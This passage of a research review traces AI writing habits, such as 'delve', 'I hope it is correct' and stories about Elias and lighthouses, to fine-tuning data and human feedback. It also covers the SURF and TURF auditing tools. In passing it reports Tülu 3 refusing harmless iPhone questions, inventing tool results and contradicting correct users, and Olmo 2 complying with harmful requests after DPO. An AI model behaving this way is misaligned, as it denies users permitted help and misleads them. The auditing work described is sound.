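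Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this score to look for ties nobody thought of in advance. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the model's internal activity into 65,536 features, most of which have a short description. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder had 32 features and worked on a summary of the whole answer, while this one responds to individual tokens, so a single recurring phrase is more likely to show up. They keep only pairs of features with a high NPMI but unrelated descriptions, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

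To test their method, Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emoji, among 990 ordinary ones. The method found the correlations, but a language model that searched the texts directly found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

They then applied the method to 10,000 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. Reading the examples, they found mathematics answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct." Tülu 3 had learned to write it too, most readily after problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even in answers to coding questions. Meta's own assistant built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, never wrote it. The sentence comes from a formatting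 instruction that Tülu 3's developers gave the model that generated the data. It is unclear whether the developers meant Tülu 3 to learn it.

### Style inherited from other models' answers

The models that write most fine-tuning answers have their own styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether an answer came from a 2024 version of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 88.9% of the time when punctuation and formatting were removed and the words of each answer were shuffled, so word choice accounts for much of the difference. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

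Two further experiments tested whether fine-tuning passes such a style on. In one, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the other, they fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on the same prompts, once with answers from Llama's instruct model and once with answers from Gemma's. A classifier told the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Only the source of the answers differed, so this is strong evidence that a model takes on the style of whichever model wrote its examples. The result doesn't show which words carried over, or whether the fine-tuned models used them more than the instruct models did.

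Grammar also carries over. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) used sequences of parts of speech, like the templates that Shaib and colleagues counted, to try to identify which model had supplied a smaller model's training answers. Its accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but too low for reliable identification.

Rewriting the answers before training doesn't necessarily remove the original style. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the five assistants' answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the source 91.4% of the time. The wording was now GPT-4o mini's, so the remaining clues were presumably in what the answers covered and how they were organised. A developer who paraphrases synthetic answers may therefore keep the original model's habits of content and also introduce the paraphrasing model's habits of wording.

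A dataset should record which model wrote each answer. An auditor can then compare the models' answers to similar prompts and see whether an overused word comes from all of the models or from one.

### Behaviour that responds to the wrong cue

Each component of a fine-tuning mix is meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests, but it also has accidental features. The prompts in a coding dataset might be unusually formal, for example, and nothing in the data indicates that the formality is irrelevant. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to use such features as cues during post-training (all the training after the base stage), so a behaviour appropriate to one chunk of the data turns up where it doesn't belong.

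They built a program called SURF to find such misplaced behaviour. An auditor first describes a failure, for example contradicting a user who is right. The program then draws up to five features from a large list, such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query is about cars", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It makes about 360 prompts this way in each round. The model under examination answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The program keeps the worst cases and gives each feature a weight:

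weight of a feature = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it

In the next round, it samples features in proportion to these weights, so it gradually concentrates on combinations that cause failures. Each search runs for up to about 20 rounds, and about 15 run in parallel because each tends to settle on different features.

When Murray and colleagues ran SURF on Tülu 3, 85% of the 75 prompts it found led to unwarranted contradiction, and a search for unnecessary code had a success rate of 47%. These percentages measure how well the search finds failures, not how often users would encounter them. The failures were not just due to the prompts' exact wording. The researchers reworded the top prompts from nine searches 20 times each and sampled 100 answers to each version, and in most searches the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent.

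SURF found misplaced behaviour in commercial models too. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Nobody outside Anthropic can trace this reply to the model's training data, so the second half of the paper turns to Tülu 3.

### Working back from an answer to the data

TURF, the companion program, starts from a bad answer and looks for the fine-tuning examples that led to it. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each answer in the fine-tuning data. TURF groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

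One model describes a bad answer in ten phrases without being told what is wrong with it. A second model, which is told, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure. For each phrase, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data, looks up their prompts, and counts how many fall into each cluster. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

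The finished Tülu 3 model answered a question about language with unwanted code when the question contained "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". This trigger had 831 hits out of 1,000. Tülu 3's training data links such words to code. For example, "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca.

A hit count is a raw count with no reference corpus, which is a familiar weakness in measuring keyness. A description that fitted 80% of all prompts would get about 800 hits even if it had nothing to do with the answer. Dividing each cluster's share of the hits by its share of the whole dataset would correct for this, much as NPMI does. The breakdown of "elucidate" by dataset is more convincing than the count of 831, because it shows that the word is concentrated in one dataset.

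Murray and colleagues describe several other ties in Tülu 3's data. They found the iPhone case with a plain keyword search.

| Feature of the prompt | Tülu 3's response | What the fine-tuning data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Asks who made another company's model | Sometimes names Tülu 3's own maker, Ai2 | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity |
| A mathematics problem with LaTeX | Code for a tool it can't run, with made-up results | One dataset with LaTeX in 23% of prompts and the tool in 65% of answers |
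| Asks when someone invented something | Sometimes denies a true fact | About 250 correct denials of false ones |
| Mentions the iPhone 13 | Refuses harmless questions | Several refusals to give technical details of the phone |
| A short, simple question | Sometimes a piece of creative fiction | Many examples with the same fault |
| A mathematics problem in two parts | "I hope it is correct" | The same sentence in 93% of answers to such prompts |

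The number of examples needed to produce a habit varies enormously. "I hope it is correct" follows two-part problems in over 100,000 examples, more than a tenth of the data, so a simple count of phrases would have found it. The 250 denials make up less than 0.03% of the data, too few to stand out in any overall rate.

These habits don't all have the same kind of cause. The creative fiction comes from bad data. In one example, a parent asks how to interest a child in reading and gets a titled short story. Tülu 3 does the same in about 8% of its answers to comparable questions. The 220 identity prompts are correct, but they contain too little for the model to learn that the answer applies only to itself.

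A good way to test whether a model responds to a cue is to add the cue to a prompt without changing the prompt's meaning. When Murray and colleagues inserted LaTeX into ordinary mathematics problems, Tülu 3's use of the unavailable tool, a Python library called sympy, rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell. They also gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed. These tests show that the finished model reacts to the cue, but only retraining on different data can show that particular examples caused the reaction.

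### Changing the data to test the cause

Murray and colleagues did retrain for two of the habits. For "I hope it is correct", they varied the number of two-part problems with the sentence and the number with it deleted. A model that never saw the sentence in fine-tuning never wrote it, so the habit didn't come from the base model. When the data included both kinds of example, the model wrote the sentence less often as the share without it grew. This is unusually direct evidence that a verbal habit comes from fine-tuning examples. However, the sentence appeared in nearly every answer to one type of prompt, so the result may not extend to a word like "crucial", which is spread thinly over many subjects.

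The other experiment concerned inventions. The 250 denials are part of CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back against users. In one example, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he didn't. Tülu 3 later wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing denials from the data or adding examples that accept true claims made the model reject fewer true claims. Every version of the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims, so these changes preserved the intended behaviour.

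Removing the rest of CoCoNot also made the model reject true facts less often, even though those prompts don't use the invention format. An investigator who looks only for examples that closely resemble a bad answer may therefore find only part of the cause.

These experiments stopped after fine-tuning, but the developers of Tülu 3 have released versions of the model saved after fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues measured several learned habits in each version. Some grew stronger in the later stages and others weaker, with no predictable pattern, but they generally did not disappear. The habits also persisted in larger models, appearing at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

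Other text in the conversation weakens these habits. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the question about an invention, Tülu 3 rejected true facts less often, even if those exchanges were themselves denials. Claude models also failed less when given Anthropic's long published system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Audits that use bare prompts may therefore overstate how often a habit appears in a finished product.

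### Elias and the lighthouse

Tülu 3's closing sentence is common in its training data in the same setting where the model uses it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, report a habit that is much harder to explain this way. They gave each of four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version, and collected 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter "Thinking" version of Olmo 3.

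At least one of eleven words appears in 88.3% of the stories. The words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one place, the lighthouse. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

To arrive at the list, a small language model extracted the names, places and occupations from each story. Hamilton and Mimno kept those used by at least half of the models and then used a statistical cut-off to select the most common. Because they chose the words for being common in these stories, some of the 88.3% is built in. The fair comparison would be with the eleven most common such words in human stories, selected in the same way. Their comparisons of individual words don't have this problem. They show uses per million words:

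| Word | Published novels | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data | Olmo 3's own stories | All four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 96 |

The novels date from 2007 to 2021, so chatbots can't have influenced them. Novels differ in register from very short stories, but 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum give similar results, with a lighthouse appearing in 0.09% of them. The share of stories that contain a name is a safer measure than how often the name occurs, since a single story can repeat its hero's name dozens of times.

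Pooled across the four models, Elias appears 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times the rate in novels and 46 times the rate in Olmo 3's post-training stories. But most of those uses come from Gemini, which writes the name 10,752 times per million words, compared with 9 for Claude. Almost all uses of Mara come from GPT-5.4-Mini. Olmo 3's training data is better compared with Olmo 3's own output. The model uses Elias 17 times as often as its post-training stories do, Elara 61 times as often and "lighthouse" 194 times as often, but it uses "conductor" less often. All four models share the lighthouse habit, but most of the names are not common to all four.

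Olmo 3's post-training stories were already skewed towards the names that the model favours, but much less towards "lighthouse". They use "Elias" about 20 times as often as novels do, and "Elara", which is practically absent from novels, appears 108 times per million words. They use "lighthouse" less than twice as often as novels do, which leaves nearly all of that word's rise unexplained.

Hamilton and Mimno also searched Olmo 3's pre-training text, where even passages classified as fiction use the words about as often as published novels do. In the post-training data they identified 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contain at least one of the eleven words. They conclude that how often the words appear in the training data can't explain why they dominate the output.

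Misclassified stories are unlikely to change this conclusion. In a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, a quarter of the passages that the classifier labelled as fiction were not fiction. If the same share of the 78,958 are not stories, the real stories use the words somewhat more than the table shows, but the correction is far too small to explain a factor of 194. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers added instruction examples and reasoning traces in the last part of the model's base training. Hamilton and Mimno give no separate rates for that material, so the evidence may have a gap there.

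A more promising explanation, which their figures don't test, is that the words are tied to a type of prompt, which would make overall prevalence the wrong comparison. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, where the characters already exist, while "Write a story" leaves everything open. Suppose that only 5,000 of the 78,958 stories answered requests as open as that, and that 3,000 of those used one of the eleven words. The overall share would be about 4%, as observed, but the share after an open request would be 60%, and the model's behaviour would no longer be very surprising. Hamilton and Mimno did find that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, though they also occurred in many other topics. Sorting the stories by how much the prompt specifies would show whether this explains the habit.

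They suggest that training teaches models to avoid the copyrighted characters and sexual content found in many of the post-training stories, so that harmless lighthouse stories remain. They leave this for future work.

### Whether the labels favoured the lighthouse

The share of stories containing any of the eleven words rises through the stages of Olmo 3's post-training data, from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each preference pair, so the rise does not show whether the preference labels favour these words. The rejected answers may contain them equally often.

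The stages also draw on different sources, so the rise from stage to stage could simply reflect which prompts each stage uses. Most of the fine-tuning stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of the stories derived from it contain one of the words. In a dataset of prompts with several constraints, the share is 20.4%. In absolute numbers, the fine-tuning data contain the most such stories, with 2,092, compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data. The last figure is especially hard to interpret because in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it generates itself.

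To show that the labels favoured the words, an investigator would need the rejected stories. They could then count how often stories with, say, a lighthouse were preferred to stories without one, using the earlier controls for length and authorship. This count should cover only the pairs that a judge labelled, which number 125,000 in Olmo 3's DPO data according to Blank and colleagues. In the unjudged pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every accepted answer, so a surplus of lighthouses would show only that this model writes about them more than the small one does. DPO could still teach the habit from those pairs, so they should be counted separately. The stories came from the "Thinking" version of Olmo 3, so both counts should use the pairs that trained that version.

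There may be just enough data for this. If rejected stories contain the eleven words as often as accepted ones do, at most about 1,100 pairs have them in only one of the two stories. That would be plenty to detect a 60% win rate, which takes about 290 pairs at the 1% significance threshold, but slightly too few to detect a 55% win rate. There would be far fewer such pairs for any single word.

Even a comparison of labels wouldn't show whether the 3,053 stories cause the habit, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain a model without them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, overstate Hamilton and Mimno's work when they describe it as tracing the pattern end to end. Their own study of 44,782 stories from 20 models gives reason to doubt that deleting those stories would be enough. When they told models not to use a list of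 overused names, the models overused new ones instead. Prompting a model is different from changing its training data, but if models tend to converge on some name or other, removing Elias from the data might only lead them to overuse another name.

### Filtering the data and retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) shows one way to choose which preference pairs to remove before retraining. The method takes prompts that a model answers differently before and after DPO, and records the pre-DPO model's internal activity as it processes each answer. The average difference in activity between the two answers is a list of numbers, called a probe, that represents the change in behaviour. The method then calculates the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranks the pairs by how closely their differences match the probe's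 direction.

The test case was a change in Olmo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. After DPO, it complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO stage, which reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced them by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Removing all the data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the responses in the pairs reduced harmful answers the most, by 84%.

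Harmful compliance changes a whole answer, but a verbal habit may change only one word in 300. The method averages the model's activity over the entire answer, so a probe for "lighthouse" or "crucial" could be too weak to rank pairs reliably. It can detect some kinds of style, because when Goodfire grouped pairs without deciding in advance what to look for, the groups included formatting changes and wordier greetings. Goodfire did not retrain the model without those pairs to see whether these habits would disappear.

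## Whether human feedback causes the overuse of words

A common explanation for ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" is that the people who rated its answers liked the word. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University tested this explanation in two studies. In the first, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, they found 50 words whose use in PubMed abstracts rose between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused. "Delves", for example, went from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. They considered several possible causes, including the base model's training text, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture and human feedback. They found the most support for human feedback, though the evidence was mixed. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, their 2025 follow-up, makes a fuller case for human feedback.

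The case has four premises:

1. Instruct models use certain words more than base models do.
2. Preference learning causes this increase, and imitation of fine-tuning examples does not.
3. The people who judge answers prefer text that contains these words.
4. Training magnifies this slight preference into a strong habit.

The argument depends on all four. For instance, if imitation caused the increase, raters might like "delve" without contributing to its overuse.

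### The increase from base to instruct model

For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. They used GPT-4o to delete repetitive loops and remarks to the user from the output, which left a little over two million words from each model. They then compared how often each lemma appeared in the two sets and used a chi-square test to identify significant differences.

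These are some of the words with the largest increases. Every published base rate is a multiple of about 0.6 per million, so a rate of 0.6 presumably means a single use. The second and last columns depend on that inference.

| Word | Uses by base model | Base rate per million | Instruct rate per million | Increase | Increase if the base model had used it once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 1 | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 4,121% |
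| firstly | 4 | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 3,815% |
| reliance | 2 | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% | 2,096% |
| underscore (verb) | 7 | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 2,463% |
| radar | 1 | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 1,245% |
| theanine | 1 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% | 781% |

Fourteen of the 19 words in the published table have a base rate of 0.6, so a single extra use by the base model would have roughly halved their percentages. "Nuanced" is still a real finding, because about 90 uses against one is far more than chance would produce. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is much more doubtful, because its 20 or so uses could all come from the continuations of one or two abstracts. Juzek and Ward explain "radar" similarly, saying that several abstracts in the sample discuss radar and that the instruct model stayed on that subject in its continuations while the base model didn't. Part of the list therefore measures how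 well each model stays on topic. Requiring a word to appear in a minimum number of documents would have removed most such cases.

The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than human authors did in the real second halves. Later training therefore seems to have moved the model away from human usage of these words. The two comparisons aren't independent, though, because both use the same instruct text. If that text happened to repeat "theanine" many times, the word's rate would be higher than in both the base model's text and the human text.

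The overlap with other research is better evidence. Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that earlier publications had described as typical of language models, and 28 of them were also on the Llama list. Later work on six model families, using the Triangulated Preference Shift, also found words such as "furthermore" that became overused mostly after the base stage. These findings support the first premise well, even if the exact percentages mean little.

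### Fine-tuning or preference learning

Like the Triangulated Preference Shift, the Llama comparison can't separate the stages of training. The instruct version went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, safety training, and tool-use training. Juzek and Ward argue that preference learning is the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to produce overuse. Their argument is hard to accept given the experiments by Sun and colleagues and Murray and colleagues, in which models picked up a style and a stock sentence from fine-tuning examples.

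The 2024 study has the same difficulty. It ran human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them through Llama 2 and measured the entropy per word, which it treats as a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model. The base model scored 1.62 on human text and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, while the chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89. ChatGPT's text was therefore more predictable than human text only for the chat model. But the chat model had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so either could have caused the difference. The score also covers every word in a text, so the difference may have little to do with "delve".

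Comparing the Tülu and Olmo checkpoints saved after each training stage could separate the two causes, but nobody seems to have tracked a list of words like "delve" and "nuanced" across them. Some recent studies have tracked related habits, with conflicting results.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models use 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 open checkpoints from five model families. In all five families, the construction was more frequent after fine-tuning than in the base model. In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it became still more frequent after DPO. In the preference data, the share of answers with the construction was 14.7% higher among chosen answers than among rejected ones for Tülu 3, and 26.5% higher for OLMo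 2.

This suggests that both stages contribute, but Peng and colleagues describe the evidence as observational. If DPO had no consistent effect, usage would still rise in both comparisons by chance a quarter of the time. The open models also didn't end up overusing the construction as the commercial ones did. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 for the human writers and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models.

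*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) attributes the larger role to fine-tuning. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts that asked for one word, such as "Name a tree". When asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then gave the same prompts to checkpoints of open models. The first row below shows how often one of these models picked "serendipity", and the other rows show how often a model gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

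| Measure | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serendipity", Olmo 3.1 32B | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Most common answer, Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Most common answer, Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Most common answer, Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the jump after fine-tuning comes from base models being bad at answering questions, so Parikh also compared the probabilities each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The Olmo 3.1 base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the answer's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. So for most categories, fine-tuning strengthened a preference the base model already had.

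"Serendipity" is different, because the base model never produced it in 199 valid answers. Fine-tuning introduced it and the later stages reduced it, which is the opposite of what the human-feedback explanation predicts. But this result covers only one word in one model, and the two smaller models never produced the word at any stage. It also may not apply to a word like "crucial" in the middle of a paragraph, since "serendipity" was given as an answer.

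Studies of how varied a model's answers are suggest that the training stage that reduces variety most depends on the recipe. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) finds that variety in OLMo 2 7B falls at every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of checkpoints called Think and Instruct. Fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in Think and 38% in Instruct, but Instruct lost more than Think during DPO. Think may have lost more in fine-tuning because its training answers for that stage came from only two teacher models. Less variety doesn't necessarily mean more overuse of words such as "delve", but these results are a reason not to assume that preference learning is always responsible.

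*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make answers too uniform. With too few examples, a model can be more or less varied than its data, but with enough examples its output approaches the data. If that holds for individual words, a well-trained model should use "delve" about as often after fine-tuning as its examples do in answer to similar prompts. An investigator could check this first and then test whether DPO raises the rate further.

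Proving that human feedback causes the overuse would require retraining. Peng and colleagues propose starting each run from the same fine-tuned model, editing only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeating the training with different random seeds. The same design would work for a list of words.

Even a clear rise in overused words during DPO in Olmo 3 wouldn't show that people caused it, since no person judged its preference pairs. These checkpoints can help separate preference learning from imitation, but testing how human raters influence word use requires a model trained on human labels.

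### The 2024 experiment on what people prefer

Juzek and Ward have twice asked people directly. For the 2024 study, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each of a set of real papers, one with at least three of the 21 focal words and one with none. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw five such pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither abstract had the words. After removing unreliable data, they had 607 ratings of 30 pairs.

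Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). In half of the pairs, the abstract with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, a significant difference. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with focal words about 52% of the time, which is well within chance. Each half had only about 300 ratings, so the margin of error was at least five or six percentage points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a slight preference.

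Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If so, those participants differed from the people who rated answers for the first version of ChatGPT, before the word had that reputation. Juzek and Ward also decided during the study to separate pairs with an early "delve" from pairs without one, after noticing how often ChatGPT put the word in the first sentence. Finally, making ChatGPT use particular words can make a text worse, as when an abstract has to include "surpasses" although nothing in the study exceeds anything else.

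### The 2025 experiment

The 2025 study avoided this problem by choosing among texts that a model had written freely. To rank them, Juzek and Ward gave each word an LHF-Score, named after "learning from human feedback", their term for RLHF and DPO together:

LHF-Score of a word = (instruct rate − base rate) / base rate × 100 / 1,000

A word's score is its percentage increase in the Llama comparison divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" scores 8.3, "underscore" 2.8 and "of" about 0.002. A text's score is the sum of the scores of its words.

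The Llama instruct model wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward dropped abstracts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, along with any that contained one of the 21 words from their first study. They paired the highest-scoring abstract from each list with the lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

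Leaving out the famous words was a sensible way to avoid the backlash against them, but the experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about "delve". The score also has the same weakness as the percentages. A single "nuanced" adds more to the score than the average total for a high-scoring abstract, and it would add half as much if the base model had used the word twice.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. Each participant compared the two abstracts in 20 of the pairs. Participants preferred the high-scoring abstract in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions (chi-square test, p ≈ 0.002).

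That test treats every rating as independent, but the ratings came from 213 people and covered only 30 pairs. This is the same error as counting each use of a word in a document as separate evidence. If a few high-scoring abstracts happened to be better written, 135 people could agree about each of them without caring about any particular word.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the average preference at 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2, and they count this as confirmation. However, that z-score tests whether the preference differs from zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose a high-scoring abstract. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, the result of tossing a coin:

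standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016

z against 0.5 = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 49% to 55.5%. The published variance between participants, 0.104, would imply an even larger standard error, about 0.027, if taken at face value. So the study's own model doesn't rule out that people have no preference over a wider range of such pairs.

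More ratings of the same 30 pairs would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having so few pairs. Collecting 4,000 ratings on 4,000 different pairs would cut the standard error to about 0.008, if participants don't differ much from one another. A true preference of 52.4% would then usually be detected.

### Who was left out, and what else differed

The exclusions removed 187 of the 400 participants: 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for finishing too few items. These exclusions probably didn't create the result, because none of the rules depended on which abstract a person preferred, and people who click at random pull the figure towards 50%.

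The exclusions make the participants less like working raters. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If that is how the preference arises, it should be strongest among hurried readers, whom the speed rule removed. Comparing fast and slow raters would test this idea directly.

The results for "nuanced" fit the argument badly. It has the highest score of any word. Yet when the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained it, that abstract won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. About eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, judging by these figures. Participants may have recognised it as an AI word, like "delve", or just not liked it. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards and ask for more data.

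The two abstracts in a pair also differed in more than their vocabulary. They shared a list of keywords and a length, but the model wrote each one from scratch, so their claims, order and clarity could differ. Raters may prefer an abstract with "firstly" and "secondly" because it is better organised. Juzek and Ward looked for such patterns and found no clear ones, but they can't rule them out.

In a tighter comparison, Peng and colleagues took answers containing "not X, but Y" and reversed the order to "Y, not X" without changing the content. Among pairs that another model had scored as equal in general quality, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 73% to 78% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth had a weaker tendency to do so in the main comparison, and the fifth tended to score the reversed order higher.

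This is better evidence of a preference for particular wording than either experiment with people, because so little else changed. But the judges were models, which may have learned the preference from human labels or from training data in which models wrote the winning answers. The obvious next step is to show minimally edited pairs to people. Half the participants could see an abstract with "underscores" and half the same abstract with "shows", each paired with the same competing abstract.

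The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. The only significant result from human raters that supports it depends on treating the ratings as independent, and the two most conspicuous words, "delve" and "nuanced", did worse than their alternatives.

### The magnification the argument needs

If the 52.4% is right, it corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. That difference is the combined effect of all the high-scoring words in an abstract, so the bonus for any one of them would usually be smaller. Preference learning would have to greatly amplify this small advantage to explain why the instruct model uses "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model.

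Some exaggeration of this kind may already occur in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines four reward models trained on the same preference dataset. For several superficial features, it compares how strongly each feature correlates with the human labels and with the models' preferences. If a feature correlated modestly with the labels but strongly with a model's preferences, that would suggest the model had exaggerated a slight skew in its data. However, this comparison covers only the reward models' scores and doesn't show how those scores affect the words an assistant uses.

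Magnification also does not explain why models overuse these particular words. Raters presumably have thousands of slight preferences, and a process that exaggerated all of them equally would not explain why "underscore" became overused and "show" did not. There are several competing explanations for the selection.

### Typicality bias

One proposed explanation is that people favour text that seems familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Skobelev and colleagues, found that annotators tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. They call this typicality bias. It implies that a reward model could reproduce human preferences perfectly and still reward conventional answers.

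The effect on an assistant follows from the DPO equation for an answer's reward, turned back round to give the new model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward consists of the answer's quality plus a typicality bonus, α × log(starting probability). Substituting this gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality / β)

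The exponent is greater than 1, so training shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. If the model starts with a 90% chance of writing "explores" and a 10% chance of writing "delves", and the two words are equally good, training changes those chances to about 99% and 1%.

Typicality bias could explain why models nearly always answer "oak" when asked for a tree, since the base models in Parikh's study already tended to rank the common answers first. It is a poor explanation for the overuse of rare words. All forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020, and typicality bias should have made such a word rarer. "Serendipity" in Parikh's study poses a similar problem, since it ranks 113th in general frequency among the 122 words the models picked.

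Typicality bias could still favor a word that is rare overall if the word is the most likely choice in a particular place. Few verbs fit "This article ___ into the causes of", and if "delves" starts with a 60% chance there, the same calculation raises it to about 69%. Fine-tuning might also have made the word common before preference learning began. But the Llama results suggest that typicality bias isn't the full explanation. Given the same half-abstracts, the base model wrote "nuanced" about once and the instruct model about 90 times. Typicality bias could have increased the word's use once it was already likely, but it doesn't explain how the word became likely.

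### Raters' regional English

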